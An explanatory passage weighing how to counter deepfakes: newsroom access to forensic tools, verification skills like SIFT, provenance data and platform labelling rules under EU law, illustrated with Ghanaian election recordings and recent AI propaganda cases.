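People who work on this problem disagree about what to fund and regulate first. Agunwa and Cobbinah emphasise access, because the Ghanaian newsrooms that needed a forensic analysis couldn't do one themselves. Dubawa told them that some paid audio tools work well but that many newsrooms can't afford them. The case for access is strongest for leaked phone calls, which give a reporter little else to check.

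But their account is also a good argument for reporting skills, since WITNESS's experts judged the speech mainly from the scene itself. Agunwa and Cobbinah still recommend the SIFT method (stop, investigate the source, find other sources, trace the origin). It is free but takes time, and it also works on genuine footage with a false description. But a newsroom can't learn it in the hour before a deadline, and even journalists who know it well may be unable to settle a case like the leaked calls.

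Provenance data would help most with genuine material such as the Ghanaian speech, but only if the camera creates a record and platforms preserve it.

Others put more responsibility on platforms. Schellmann and colleagues argue that platforms earn money from attention whether or not a post is true, and usually act only under pressure from advertisers or regulators. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks, but doesn't strictly require them. The AI Act does require people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but Rijsbosch and colleagues say its exemption for purely personal use could cover many social media users. If platforms had stronger duties to label deepfakes, their labels could reach far more people than one newsroom can, but careless labelling would also mislead far more people.

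The disagreement is partly about how large the threat is. TrueMedia's founder, Oren Etzioni, acknowledged to GeekWire that there were plenty of deepfakes in 2024, "but not quite at the level that we expected".

Since then, the problem has grown in several places. Supposedly leaked conversations circulated around elections in Bolivia and Iraq in 2025, and a convincing AI-generated news anchor discussed Ecuador's referendum. During that year's war between Israel and Iran, people shared a montage of four supposed CCTV clips of Israeli strikes that showed signs of being AI-generated. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 49.6% of organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge and 42.3% a moderate one. These are fact-checkers' experiences and don't measure how many votes or opinions changed.

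Some successful AI propaganda doesn't pretend to be real. In the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran, pro-Iranian accounts published very popular videos in the style of Lego films, and the makers admitted that the Iranian government was a client, according to RMIT. A detector would correctly identify these videos as AI-made, but viewers already knew that, and journalists still had to find out who paid for them.

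The two Ghanaian cases support different priorities. GHOne needed outside experts to answer the campaign's denial, so better access to them would have saved it time. The fact-checkers who examined the Bawumia recording already had a detector and published their finding before the vote. A better detector would have added little to that finding, but a label on every copy of the recording could have shown the finding to many more of the people who heard it.
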